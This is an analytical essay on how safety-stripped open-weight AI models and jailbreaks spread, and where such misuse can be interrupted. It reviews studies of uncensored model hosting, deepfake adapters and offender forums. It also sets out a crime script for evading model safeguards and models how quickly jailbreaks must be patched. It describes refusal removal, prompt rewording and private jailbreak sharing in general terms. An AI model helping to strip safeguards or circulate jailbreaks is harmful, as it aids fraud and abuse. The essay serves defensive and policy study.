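Most people who make altered models follow somebody else's recipe. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for "uncensored" language models on the largest public site for sharing AI models. The label covers models whose makers removed the safety training and models that never had any. The team trained a classifier on 1,218 known examples and as many ordinary models. The classifier used each model's description and the models it was built from, because a model built from an uncensored one is probably uncensored too. By July 2025 it had found 11,598 uncensored models.

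In 548 cases, the makers edited the model's parameters directly to suppress refusals, which takes fewer resources than further training. Only 180 of them named the code they used, and they named just six scripts in total. Many makers apparently ran code written by the few people who had worked out the method.

A recipe can also become a program that does the work automatically. 10a Labs, a security company, reports that this happened in late 2025 in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), its study of altered language models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Until then, people who made these models had needed to understand how a model works inside. After the program's release, the number of new altered models published each month rose from about 89 to about 338. The number of makers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

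The program was probably not the only cause. It accounted for a little over half of the new models, and the remaining 150 or so a month were still well above the earlier rate. Some of those may also have come from the program, since a fifth of the altered models had no information in their descriptions about how they were made.

People with openly criminal aims share recipes as well. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 listings that involved uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications. In the other 12, experienced members explained how to build a private alternative to a paid criminal chatbot and recommended models for it. By comparison, an ordinary public site had 11,598 models, so most people who use uncensored models probably don't find them through underground forums.

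### From one original to many copies

10a Labs counted 3,471 altered models and 8,164 repackaged copies of them, an average of about 2.4 copies per model. Repackagers compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely, so that it fits on a home computer. They are mostly not the people who alter the models, and only 24 per cent of those who altered models also repackaged them.

Altered models come from many makers, 61 per cent of whom published only one. Repackaging is much more concentrated. Three accounts produced 52 per cent of the copies, and the largest, which takes requests from users, produced 36 per cent by itself. Demand is also uneven, with other people making about 1,800 copies of one maker's 192 models, an average of more than nine per model. Excluding that maker lowers the overall average from 2.4 copies per model to about 1.9.

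Companies also take part in this exchange. One commercial AI service commissioned an altered model from a well-known maker, and hobbyists then produced 73 repackaged copies of it.

Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern, with compressed copies making up about three-quarters of their collection. A third of the models were also available on at least one of five other hosting sites. Compression did not bring the refusals back. In a small test, compressed copies answered 68 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 72 per cent for the models they were made from.

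Ease of installation seems to affect use more than the number of models available. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects that used or recommended altered models. People started about 30 projects a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began several months before the automated program appeared, while a popular installation service was maturing. One family of altered models, available through that service by default, powered 30 per cent of the projects. Another 110 projects mentioned Telegram, where a user can talk to an altered model without a suitable computer.

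It is unclear how many of these projects are harmful. 10a Labs classified 25 per cent as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, with no category for harmless projects. The labels came from an AI classifier that nobody checked against human judgement. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals read the 229 projects they found. The reviewers judged most benign and 14 (6 per cent) malicious, all for sexual role-play or stories. The two teams used different definitions and collected their projects at different times, but the gap is a reason to treat the 25 per cent figure with caution.

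### What download counts show

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) counted 8,608 altered language models from 1,303 accounts on the same large hosting site. The models had been downloaded 43.1 million times by September 2025, and models from five accounts made up 60.6 per cent of those downloads. The article's abstract mistakenly attributes that share to the top 5 per cent of providers (about 65 accounts), and 10a Labs repeats the error.

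The altered models had 43 million downloads, compared with 38.4 million for one ordinary model on the same site, and they made up less than half a per cent of everything on the site. Download counts also don't measure the number of users. Someone who rents a new computer for each session may download a model dozens of times, while a single download can supply a service with thousands of customers.

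The download figures from Lin and colleagues are even easier to misread as a measure of demand for altered models. Their average of 15,461 per model implies about 179 million downloads in total. A third of these were of the five most downloaded models, which are ordinary releases from their developers that the team included because it considered them to lack safeguards.

The altered models generally comply with unsafe requests. Sokhansanj put 50 such requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. The altered models complied with 80.0 per cent and the unaltered models with 19.2 per cent, and some small models complied as often as much larger ones. These rates measure only compliance, and a small model can comply but give a wrong answer.

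### Models of real people

Image models spread in much the same way, except that people mostly share adapters. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) examined a popular site for image models and found 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged as depicting a celebrity, four-fifths of them adapters. People downloaded these models 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024.

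Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded the models, with an average of about 5,300 downloads per account. One account had uploaded 975 models, and almost half had uploaded just one. Users could tip the creators, but tips for all the models totaled roughly $1,500, so few uploaders can have shared models for the tips.

The "celebrity" tag was misleading, since one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Hawkins and colleagues looked more closely at about 2,100 models of identifiable people and found that 96 per cent depicted women. They did not generate any pictures, for ethical reasons, and instead judged each model's purpose from its name, tags and description. Many descriptions hinted at sexual use, but the study cannot show how many downloaders made sexual images.

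Making such an adapter takes a few photographs and a good home computer, and public tutorials explain the process, so the recipe is almost as easy to obtain as a finished adapter. Someone with the recipe can target a classmate or a former partner even if nobody else has published an adapter of that person. Counts of public models don't include adapters made for private use.

### Recipes in abuse-image communities

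Communities that produce child sexual abuse images are the best-documented case of people sharing recipes as well as finished models. Hughes and colleagues cite an Anglia Ruskin University study that found members were retraining models with adapters, partly to suit their own purposes and partly to get around the original models' restrictions. The Anglia Ruskin researchers read posts on dark-web forums, where members learned from guides and videos and advised each other. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images from the internet, reported in 2023 that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then work offline, undetected.

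These communities have unusually strong reasons to share. Someone who teaches others to produce images may receive new images in return, and does not create competitors as a fraudster does by explaining a good method. Hosted services also suit these offenders poorly because they filter requests and keep records that the police can obtain. This explanation is inferred from how the groups differ, but it would account for the contrast with hacking forums, where Hughes and colleagues saw little joint work on prompts.

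Some of the material also reaches public sites. The image site that Hawkins and colleagues studied reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images and removing another five to ten models a month. Neither figure measures how many models circulate in private groups.

### Why many offenders prefer hosted models

Forum members mostly treat local models as a fallback and still struggle to jailbreak hosted ones, even though altered models are free, private and compliant. Local models are slower and weaker than hosted ones, and Hughes and colleagues point out that they also need substantial computing resources.

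Dupont and colleagues quote a forum member who asked how long it would take to train a model for writing malware on a single home graphics card. Another member answered that it would take months to years, and that the model would only meet narrow needs. A third wrote that a home system would never reach even 1 per cent of what commercial models offer. These members were exaggerating to show off their knowledge, but the forum's threads also suggest that members preferred commercial models. Of 61 threads about legal AI products, 32 mentioned ChatGPT and only six mentioned Llama, one of the model families that people alter most often.

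The difficulty of installing a model also deters people. One forum member offered $120 an hour for advice and help setting one up. The seller of a well-known criminal chatbot told the forum that anyone could get similar results from the open-weight model behind it, which suggests that customers had been paying for convenience.

Most altered models are also not meant for hacking. Lin and colleagues found 3,446 models whose descriptions mentioned sexual role-play and 413 whose descriptions mentioned offensive cybersecurity. A small model on a laptop may be good enough for someone writing erotic fiction, but an attacker who needs working code for a new software flaw will immediately notice its lower quality.

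Sexual images come from mainstream products as well as altered models. Early in 2026, users of X produced sexualised images of real people with Grok's image generator, which had very few restrictions. Hughes and colleagues argue that a mainstream product like this can do harm on a different scale from specialist tools, because people can use it immediately without training.

### Why the age of a safeguard matters

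Offenders prefer hosted models because they are better, but that advantage is temporary. Once an open-weight model gains an ability that only hosted models had, someone will remove its safety training. Even perfect safeguards on the hosted models then do very little to keep that ability from offenders, so safeguards matter most on the newest models.

How long a safeguard remains useful also depends on the computers that offenders can use. 10a Labs found that makers of altered models concentrate on those with three to eight billion parameters, which run on an ordinary laptop or graphics card. Offenders who rely on models of this size have to wait until one has the ability they want. With rented or stolen access to powerful computers, they can get that ability sooner from a larger open-weight model, once somebody has altered it. The automated program has presumably made that alteration faster.

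### Removals, releases and laws

Hosting sites are the obvious place to intervene because nearly everyone gets altered models from them. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, pointed out that people download these models from mainstream sites for sharing models and code, although one congressman described them as available on "kind of the black market" after a demonstration for members of the US House of Representatives in April 2026.

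Those sites have rules, but they enforced them unevenly at the time of these studies. The large language-model site relied mostly on users to report problems. Lin and colleagues found that it had marked only 16.5 per cent of the uncensored models as not suitable for all audiences, a warning that leaves the model online. The image site that Hawkins and colleagues studied prohibited displaying sexual depictions of real people, but did not clearly prohibit models that could produce them. It was much stricter about children, and the researchers found no models there for making realistic images of minors. A site can therefore keep out a category of model when it actively looks for it.

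It is less clear whether removing models reduces the overall supply. After 10a Labs collected its data, one of the three largest repackaging accounts disappeared from the language-model site, along with the 936 copies it had published. 10a Labs argues that removing models at the source achieves little because copies persist elsewhere, but it did not count how many of the 936 survived.

Repackaging is concentrated among a few accounts, which suggests that sites would achieve more by acting against them than against a thousand makers. But much of the repackagers' work is automated, so others could replace them fairly easily. Some also convert thousands of harmless models, and banning their accounts would remove those too. A more proportionate rule would require repackagers to exclude models whose descriptions advertise the removal of safeguards. Makers could respond by changing the descriptions,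 but that would at least make the models harder to find.

Developers have the most influence before they release a model. Hawkins and colleagues found that uploads of celebrity models jumped in August 2024, when a better open-weight image model came out. By December, 44 per cent of new adapters for that model on the site depicted identifiable people. A developer that expects this can withhold a model, delay it, or try to make its safeguards harder to remove. Sokhansanj found that Microsoft's Phi family fell from 3.5 to 1.4 per cent of altered models despite new versions, and suggests that its specialised training may make the safeguards harder to remove. The people who alter models may also have preferred other models.

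One developer's caution has a limited effect if others release similar models. Chinese models were the basis for 1 per cent of the altered models and copies that appeared in early 2024 and 55 per cent of those that appeared in the second quarter of 2025, and the share has since stayed near half. 10a Labs attributes the change to which models were available. Licence terms have even less effect. Of the 52 websites that Lin and colleagues found running on uncensored models, 25 were breaking a licence that restricted commercial use.

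Laws can reach people whom hosting rules cannot, including those who trade models privately. Many deepfake laws deal with the images rather than the tools used to make them. Britain's Online Safety Act, for example, prohibited sharing intimate deepfakes, and critics objected that it did not cover making them. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the British government introduced in February 2025, targeted the tools and recipes. As introduced, it created an offence of possessing, making or distributing an AI model made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. It also extended an existing ban on manuals for abusing children to cover guides to making such images with AI.

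Such an offence lets police act on a model or guide found on a suspect's computer without first proving that the suspect used it. It works best against an adapter with only one plausible purpose. Cases involving a general image model that will produce anything are harder, because prosecutors would have to show that somebody made or adapted it for abuse images.

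## At which steps can the misuse be interrupted?

A law against possessing an image model made for abuse addresses one step in a longer sequence. The offender must first hear of the model and obtain it, and may later use, sell or share the images it generates. Criminologists use crime script analysis to set out such a sequence and look for places to interrupt it.

### From restaurants to car theft

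Derek Cornish adapted the method from cognitive science in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994). Roger Schank and Robert Abelson had suggested in the 1970s that people store their knowledge of everyday routines as something like theatre scripts. Someone who knows the restaurant script expects to go in, wait for a table, read the menu, order, eat, pay and leave. The script has variants, or "tracks", for different kinds of restaurant. In the fast-food track, customers usually pay before they eat.

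Offenders also have routines, and Cornish argued that practice can make a planned crime look impulsive. He proposed a standard list of scenes, from preparation to exit, that analysts could apply to any offence. Offenders' own accounts tend to leave things out, and an analyst who has to fill in every scene will notice when the preparation or aftermath is missing.

Situational crime prevention tries to stop particular crimes by making them harder, riskier or less rewarding, without changing anyone's motives or knowing in advance who the offenders are. For example, a steering lock makes car theft harder and a camera makes it riskier. Cornish and Clarke (2003) proposed 25 such techniques. A crime script helps show at which scene each technique could work and how several modest obstacles might add up.

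The tracks matter because a measure that works against one may do nothing against another. A joyrider and a professional thief may break into a car in the same way, but only the professional has to hide the car, disguise it and find a buyer. Closer checks on a car's identity would therefore hinder the professional but not the joyrider.

Cornish also observed that police paid more attention to how thieves disguise stolen cars than to information that might prevent the thefts, because their job was detection. Something similar may have happened with AI. Developers can easily measure how often a jailbreak works on their own models, so there are many more figures for that step than for what offenders do before and after it.

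### Building a script from forum posts

Hutchings and Holt (2015), in *A crime script analysis of the online stolen data market*, provide the most useful model for studying an illicit trade in techniques. They read 1,889 exchanges between buyers and sellers on 13 forums, ten in Russian and three in English, and sorted what people did under the nine standard scenes:

| Scene | What the traders did |
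|---|---|
| Preparation | set up software and accounts, learned to stay anonymous, chose a market, studied the trade |
| Entry | learned the market's rules and slang |
| Pre-condition | obtained or made something to sell |
| Instrumental pre-condition | advertised it and sometimes had moderators check it |
| Instrumental initiation | exchanged news of the police and negotiated |
| Instrumental actualisation | made or received payment |
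| Doing | packed and delivered the goods |
| Post-condition | looked after their reputations and exchanged currency |
| Exit | laundered the proceeds |

Much of the evidence for the first scene came from people teaching one another. The researchers found 15 long tutorials on anonymity and security, ten advertisements for paid tuition and 33 people asking for specialist knowledge. Two more people offered themselves as apprentices. There was less evidence for later scenes, because buyers and sellers negotiated in private and money launderers rarely explained their methods.

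The tutorials also did not always match what people did. The advice in one was to change location every thirty minutes, yet many advertisers boasted of being online almost constantly. Some of the information was wrong, such as a seller's claim that American passports contained GPS receivers. A script that relies on tutorials may therefore describe an unusually careful offender, or include steps that no offender takes.

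*Understanding eWhoring* also studies forum posts, but *Crime script analysis for adult image-based sexual abuse* uses transcripts from 18 New Zealand prosecutions of people who shared intimate images for revenge. It identifies points of intervention at eight stages. *Child sexual abuse material on the darknet* relies on interviews with online investigators. Court files are better evidence of what offenders did than forum posts are, but they cover only offenders whom the police caught and prosecuted. Investigators likewise know most about the cases that reached them.

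Hashem Dehghanniri and Borrion (2021), in *Crime scripting*, reviewed more than 100 scripts published between 1994 and 2018 and confirmed that crime scripting was growing in popularity. Hutchings and Holt note, however, that there are no established guidelines for which data a script should use or how to check it. Dehghanniri (2020) warns that a poor script gives a wrong or incomplete picture of the crime, which defeats its purpose of helping to choose effective measures. Ekblom and Gill (2015), in *Rewriting the Script*, want to develop the approach but consider its psychological foundation unclear and too narrow for current research.

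### Scripts of crimes that use AI

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) divides AI-assisted fraud into six stages: planning, gathering information about targets, falsifying identities or documents, engaging the victim, evasion and scaling up. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, based the stages on British fraud law and reported incidents, and had police and policy experts check the test scenarios. "Evasion" here means avoiding the controls that detect fraud. The paper treats getting past a model's safeguards as a condition of the test rather than a stage.

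Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, looked for AI in conversations about fraud. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities on Dread, a large dark-web forum, and assigned each community to a stage:

- capability, meaning hacking tools and infrastructure
- acquiring stolen data
- sharing fraud techniques
- forging identities
- execution, for which they used a community about banks
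- extraction, meaning laundering and cashing out

Only 1,102 posts and comments, or 0.3 per cent, mentioned AI. Of these, 682 came from the hacking community and eight from the execution and extraction communities combined. Those two communities produced just under 5 per cent of the material, so they would have accounted for about 52 of the mentions if AI had come up equally often everywhere.

Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that AI has entered the early, knowledge-building stages but barely reached the later ones. There is an exception: people who discussed forged identities, a later stage, mentioned AI slightly more often than people who discussed fraud techniques (0.18 against 0.17 per cent). The execution community first mentioned AI 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the extraction community after 27 months. The team offers these delays as a preliminary estimate of how much warning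 defenders might get. With three mentions in one community and five in the other, a single overlooked post could change either figure by months.

The team also acknowledges that people may use AI in the later stages without discussing it on a semi-public forum. A launderer who asks a chatbot to draft a letter to a bank has little reason to mention it. Even the conversations about AI contain little about evasion, since the category of search terms that included jailbreaks produced only 77 of 1,458 matches.

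A script can make one person seem to carry out an offence from beginning to end. On Dread, 71.6 per cent of users posted in only one stage, and Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that the later stages belong to separate groups of specialists. But most users posted so little that they could hardly have appeared in several stages. The statistical comparison behind the conclusion also did not adjust for the communities' sizes, so large ones were likely to look connected and small ones isolated. In fact, 259 people posted about both banks and laundering, when only about 140 would have done so if the two were unrelated. Some people clearly do follow a fraud through several stages, as 89 accounts were active in all three later stages and at least one earlier one.

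### A script for getting around safeguards

Nobody seems to have published a crime script for evading an AI system's safeguards, so this one is a reconstruction from the evidence on forums, markets and altered models. No one has tested it against a set of real cases. It has seven scenes and two tracks, one for a hosted model and one for a model the offender has downloaded.

On the hosted track, a fraudster hears in a chat group that a jailbreak works, looks for someone who will vouch for it, and opens, buys or steals an account. The fraudster tries the jailbreak, perhaps several times, and uses the answers to deceive victims. The money then has to pass through somebody's bank account. Afterwards, the fraudster may share the jailbreak to gain status or keep it secret so that it keeps working.

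A fraudster who uses a downloaded model hears of an altered version, reads what other users say about it, and installs it or pays someone to do so. The model complies, but its answers may not be good enough. The fraud itself and the movement of the money are much the same as with a provider's hosted model. Keeping the altered model secret has less value, because no provider can patch it.

| Scene | Track | Who can act | What they can do | Evidence they would see |
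|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing of a technique | both | forum and chat platforms, police | remove posts, close groups | posts, advertisements, invitations |
| Judging the source | both | public platforms, police | remove ratings, publicise sellers' frauds | reviews, votes, complaints |
| Getting access | hosted | AI provider, payment companies, owners of stolen accounts | check identities, restrict or close accounts | sign-ups, payments, unusual logins |
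| Getting access | downloaded | developers before release, hosting sites, police where possession is illegal | withhold a model, remove copies, prosecute | model descriptions, download counts, seized computers |
| Trying it | hosted | AI provider | refuse, filter, patch, ban | requests, refusals, repeated attempts |
| Trying it | downloaded | usually nobody, or a company that rents out computers | close the rental account | usually nothing outside the user's own machine |
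| Using the output in an offence | both | victims, employers, email and social media companies | verify identities, block messages, remove images, repair software | fake profiles, messages, malware, images |
| Cashing out | both | banks, payment companies, cryptocurrency exchanges, police | delay, freeze or reverse payments | transfers, mule accounts, victims' reports |
| Passing it on or hiding it | hosted | public platforms, AI provider | remove the text, patch | reposts, many similar requests |
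| Passing it on or hiding it | downloaded | hosting sites | remove uploads | new copies and adapters |

The chances to interrupt misuse differ most between hosted and downloaded models at the steps where the offender gets access and tries the technique. With a hosted model, both steps take place on the provider's system, so each layer of its safeguards is a separate chance to stop the offender. Hardly anyone can interfere once a downloaded model is on the offender's computer. The later steps involve roughly the same banks, platforms and victims for both kinds of model.

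The available evidence also depends on whether the model is hosted or downloaded. Under *FALC* (2026), a proposed framework for investigating crimes that involve AI, investigators would ask what the user did, how they interacted with the system and what they intended. A hosted provider's records may answer all three questions. For a downloaded model, investigators will usually need the suspect's computer. *FALC* adds that as systems become more autonomous, it will be harder to link a harmful action to a particular instruction, which investigators need to do to hold a person responsible.

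More points of control help because small obstacles can accumulate. Suppose that each control stopped one attempt in five. About 64 per cent of attempts would get past two controls, but only 33 per cent would get past five. This calculation overstates the protection on the hosted track because it assumes that the controls fail independently. Someone skilled enough to defeat a filter is probably also good at replacing a banned account, and a person who fails can try again.

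For downloaded models, criminal law can supply one of the missing controls. Cornish pointed out that some offences already address earlier steps in a crime script, such as the British offence of "going equipped", which covers carrying tools for a theft. The British offence of making or possessing an AI model for generating child abuse images is similar. The bill containing it became the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material*, from the British youth justice centre YJLC, reported that further offences under the Act were due to take effect on 29 June. But the police need a reason to search someone's computer, so a possession offence does little to stop people who have attracted no attention.

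### When offenders switch tracks

Criminologists call it displacement when offenders respond to an obstacle by changing their method, target or location. Hutchings and Holt saw traders move to other markets when a forum closed or banned them. If an AI model refuses a request, an offender can likewise try another hosted model, download an altered one or pay for a dark AI service.

Cornish suggested anticipating such changes with what he called a script permutator. He imagined each scene of a crime as a cube with a different method on each face, so that turning one cube produced a new version of the crime. A professional car theft with five scenes and two methods for each has 32 possible versions (2⁵). Only a few will work well enough to become routine, and a defender can ask which of those a new measure would make more attractive.

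Offenders can also skip steps. The Global Initiative's *Abuse at scale* describes a platform, targeted in the Operation Cumberland investigation, where people could buy AI-made child abuse images without knowing how to make them. The buyers never had to obtain a model or get past its safeguards. A provider's controls could affect them only by hindering whoever made the images, and that person may have been using a downloaded model.

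How much an offender loses by switching models depends on the alternatives. Mai and colleagues put requests for help with romance scams, impersonating executives and identity theft to 14 models, including two open-weight ones fine-tuned to remove their safeguards. Across all the models, 5.6 per cent of the answers contained material ready to use or better, compared with 22.5 per cent for the two altered models. The choice of model made far more difference than the simple jailbreaks the team tried, which had almost no effect. The team notes that more sophisticated jailbreaks would probably have worked better.

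The altered models complied more readily, but their answers were not more informative. An ordinary commercial model from Mistral had the highest predicted score on a separate scale for how well the answers brought together useful information. An offender whom one provider refuses may therefore do better with another hosted model with weaker safeguards than with a small model run at home. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, and an altered version of a newer open-weight model would presumably give better answers.

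Switching to a downloaded model also takes time. A beginner who cannot install one may give up, while someone running a profitable fraud has a strong reason to persist. The forum studies cannot show how many people switched because they do not follow the same people before and after a safeguard changed. A safeguard might prevent some harm even if everyone switched, provided the downloaded models were less capable.

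Some defences also help offenders by accident. Cornish repeats an observation that posters warning of pickpockets led subway passengers to check their wallets, which showed thieves where to look. A detailed explanation of why a model refused might likewise show offenders what to change, although it would also help users with innocent purposes.

### Is evasion the hard part?

An obstacle achieves most at a scene that offenders already find difficult, although listing the scenes in a script can make them all seem equally important. For many frauds, getting help from an AI model is probably not one of the difficult scenes. Fraudsters could contact victims with copied messages long before chatbots existed, and a jailbreak does not supply a money mule, a willing person with a bank account. On the carding forum that Dutch police copied, specialists in managing mules charged up to half of the money.

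Hughes and colleagues make a similar point about growth, using a model from earlier research on cybercrime as a kind of business. In this model, a new method must first overcome barriers to entry and then faces separate bottlenecks as it expands. They describe the dull work of administration, managing customers and cashing out as a key barrier for many schemes. AI could remove some of this work, mostly without a jailbreak.

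The conversations on Dread also suggest that moving the money is difficult. Posts in the laundering community received a median of four comments, compared with three in the hacking, stolen-data and fraud-technique communities and two in those about forged documents and banks. Sundriyal and colleagues suggest that laundering posts draw more discussion because each case needs its own advice, depending on the source of the money, the country and the acceptable delay. They add that a small community may simply be more sociable, and the comment counts can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

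Results from the altered models also support this. Although these models had lost much of their tendency to refuse, more than three-quarters of their answers to Mai and colleagues did not provide ready-to-use material. For those models and those frauds, an offender who got past the safeguards would still have had most of the work to do. However, the tests covered only text, and a language model graded the answers, sometimes wrongly. The team also did not compare the models with people using an ordinary search engine, so the results cannot show how much the models would have added to what an offender could find alone.

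Unlike AI safeguards, measures at the cashing-out stage of a fraud don't depend on how the messages were produced. A bank that delays a suspicious transfer can stop a romance scam whether the messages came from a hosted model, a downloaded one or a person.

With other offences, there is little or no chance to intervene after the model answers. Someone who makes sexual images of a child has already committed the crime when the model produces them, and may never contact a victim or receive any money. An attacker who obtains working code for a software flaw still has to use it, but may need only minutes to do so. Because the harm follows so closely once the safeguards are evaded, controls on access and on the model's answers matter far more in these cases than they do for an ordinary scam.

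## How soon must a safeguard be patched?

Once a jailbreak for a hosted model starts to circulate, people can use it and pass it on until the provider patches it. How quickly the provider must patch it depends mainly on how fast the jailbreak spreads and how long people need to use it before they can do any harm.

### From hours to months

The quickest patch is usually a change to a filter. Retraining the model costs much more, so providers do it less often. Julien Piet and colleagues, who built the *JailbreaksOverTime* dataset, note that the safety training of models in use often lags the latest jailbreaks by months or more.

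Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the company's protections against people who want help with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic can often adjust a filter within one to ten days, but an attack that exposes a fundamental weakness may require a new kind of defence, which takes weeks to months. Developers cannot patch copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

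Building the new filter is a small part of the delay. In one test, Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to make a filter and one to two hours to evaluate it, but deploying a filter can take days. The provider also has to notice the jailbreak first. Exposure starts when someone first uses the jailbreak, so a company that fixes every reported jailbreak within a day of the report may still leave one open for months.

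### What a week's delay costs

In 1969 Frank Bass published a model of how new consumer products find buyers, and it offers a way to estimate what each day of delay costs. Some people take up a product on their own, and others do so because earlier buyers influence them:

dN/dt = (p + qN/M)(M − N)

- N is the number of people who have adopted the product so far, and dN/dt is the number of new adopters per day.
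- M is the number who will ever adopt it, so M − N is the number still to come.
- p, the coefficient of innovation, is the share of the remaining people who adopt each day without any influence from earlier users.
- q, the coefficient of imitation, measures how strongly earlier users draw in others. The model multiplies it by N/M, the share who have already adopted, so imitation matters more as the product spreads.

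For a jailbreak, p would cover people who come across it on a public site and q would cover those who copy it from someone they know. If nobody has it at the start, the number of users after t days is:

N(t) = M(1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

As an invented example, suppose that a jailbreak could eventually reach 1,000 people, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.3 per day. About a dozen people take it up on the first day, nearly all on their own. By day 7 there are about 56 new users a day, 48 of them through imitation. The daily number of new users peaks around day 11, then falls as fewer people are left to take it up.

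The number of users alone doesn't show how long they had the jailbreak. A better measure is the user-day, which means one person having a working jailbreak for one day. Adding up the users on every day before the patch gives the total exposure:

| Patch after | Users reached | Accumulated user-days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 | 6 |
| 3 days | 47 | 61 |
| 7 days | 200 | 511 |
| 14 days | 709 | 3,654 |

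Doubling the delay from 7 to 14 days multiplies the exposure about sevenfold, because the second week starts with 200 users and the first with none. Slow providers therefore gain the most from patching a day sooner, which prevents about 676 user-days of exposure when the delay is 14 days and about 37 when it is three.

The sevenfold increase depends on the chosen numbers. If q were 0.1, the exposure would be about 302 user-days after one week and 1,475 after two, a roughly fivefold increase. If a jailbreak has already reached nearly everyone who wants it, doubling the delay roughly doubles the exposure.

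Nobody appears to have fitted these parameters to jailbreaks. The review *On Online Attention Dynamics* (2022) describes how researchers have used similar models for other things people share. In *The power of a good idea*, Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues fitted epidemic models to the spread of Feynman diagrams, a method of calculation, among physicists in the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union after the Second World War. The review adds that later work on online rumours got better results by including people who had met a rumour but not yet taken it up. Many forum members likewise read about a jailbreak long before they try one.

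Fitting a model like this requires knowing when each person adopted the idea. Outside researchers can date the posts that share a jailbreak, but they can't see who pastes it into a chatbot. Providers can see at least some of that traffic, so they could estimate p and q for jailbreaks they have already caught.

The model also leaves out people who lose interest, and it counts a bored student and a fraudster equally. Its figures show how exposure grows with delay but don't measure the resulting harm.

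### When a replacement appears

A patch rarely ends the problem, because people look for another way in. Suppose that someone finds a new jailbreak seven days after each patch and that it spreads from zero at the same rate as the last one:

| Patch after | Share of days with a working jailbreak | Average number of people who have one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 13% | 0.7 |
| 3 days | 30% | 6 |
| 7 days | 50% | 37 |
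| 14 days | 67% | 174 |

Quick patching still helps a great deal, even though it means more jailbreaks per year. But a replacement jailbreak would probably start with some users, because the people who used the last one already know where to look. If all 200 users from the first week got the replacement on its first day, the next seven-day window would add about 3,143 user-days instead of 511. Providers therefore have more reason to patch quickly for the second jailbreak than for the first.

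How soon a replacement appears also depends on the quality of the patch. When OpenAI blocked the well-known prompts of 2023, researchers got many working again by rewording them. In the invented example, a patch that arrives after three days but holds for only one day leaves an average of 15 people with a working jailbreak, while a patch that takes seven days but holds for 30 leaves about 14. A provider might reasonably choose the slower patch if it can do only one, but it could also block the exact wording at once and work on the broader fix afterwards.

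In May 2025, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for its protected models to be available on at most 10–20% of days. If a new one appeared seven days after each patch, the company would have to patch it within about one or two days to meet that forecast. If patching took ten days, each patch would have to hold for 40 to 90 days. The forecast therefore depends on such jailbreaks being rare as well as on fast patching.

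Some evidence suggested that they were rare. In a public challenge against an earlier version of the filters, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions, but only four managed all eight, after an average of 50 hours of work. However, the filters Anthropic later deployed were smaller and aimed to block fewer harmless requests, so they may have been easier to defeat.

### Thirty people who say nothing

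Suppose that a closed group of 30 people keeps a jailbreak secret from the provider for 90 days. If all of them have it from the start, the exposure is 2,700 user-days. That is more than five times the exposure from the public jailbreak patched after a week, and about three-quarters of the exposure from the one patched after two weeks.

The comparison is even less favourable over a longer period. If a provider patches each public jailbreak in a series after seven days, an average of 37 people have a working one, only slightly more than the 30 in the closed group. If it patches each one after three days, the average falls to six, and the closed group becomes by far the larger problem. Finding what the group is using would then achieve more than patching even faster.

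A jailbreak that spreads widely reaches many people quickly but gives the provider many chances to notice it, while one that stays in a small group may go unnoticed for a long time. Ordinary software flaws show a similar pattern. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) describes a study by Bilge and Dumitras, who used data from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. These attacks lasted 312 days on average. Once the flaws became public, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times.

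The comparison with software has limits, because a jailbreak passes through the provider's systems every time someone uses it, while a software company usually can't watch its customers' computers. The provider can discover a private jailbreak without anybody reporting it, but automated methods for updating filters tend to favour common jailbreaks. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), for example, describes a defence that searches for new collections of jailbreaks on a schedule, such as weekly or monthly, and uses popularity to help choose among them. A jailbreak that 30 people keep to themselves wouldn't be in any of those collections.

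Anthropic considers it unlikely that someone planning an attack with a weapon of mass destruction would get help from a privately traded jailbreak. The seller would have to find the jailbreak well before everybody else and sell it only to people who would not report it, even though Anthropic pays up to $26,000 for a universal one. The buyer would have to be one of those few customers and accept the risk of detection. This argument is reasonable for a rare kind of buyer and well-defended topics, but it is weaker for fraud or sexual images, where many more people want help. One family of prompts from 2023 stayed on Discord for more than three months before it reached a public website.

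### How long does the user need it?

Measured in user-days, 30 people with access for 90 days count the same as 2,700 people with access for one day, but for some kinds of misuse the risks are very different. Anthropic assumes that a non-expert trying to make a weapon of mass destruction would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. On that assumption, a jailbreak that works for two days would give such a person little help, although the company acknowledges that someone might get a useful plan quickly and carry it out later without the model.

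In the invented example, if the provider patches the public jailbreak after seven days, about 149 people can use it for at least one full day and nobody can use it for ten days. If the patch comes after 14 days, about 641 people can use it for at least one day and 73 for at least ten days. Everyone in the closed group has a working jailbreak for 90 days. A person with a long project therefore gains far more from being in the closed group than from reading public posts.

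Fast patching is much less useful when a single answer can cause serious harm. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) argue that it works best when each failure does little harm, because the provider can then fix the safeguard before much harm builds up. A patch can't take back an abusive image or a working attack program that someone already has.

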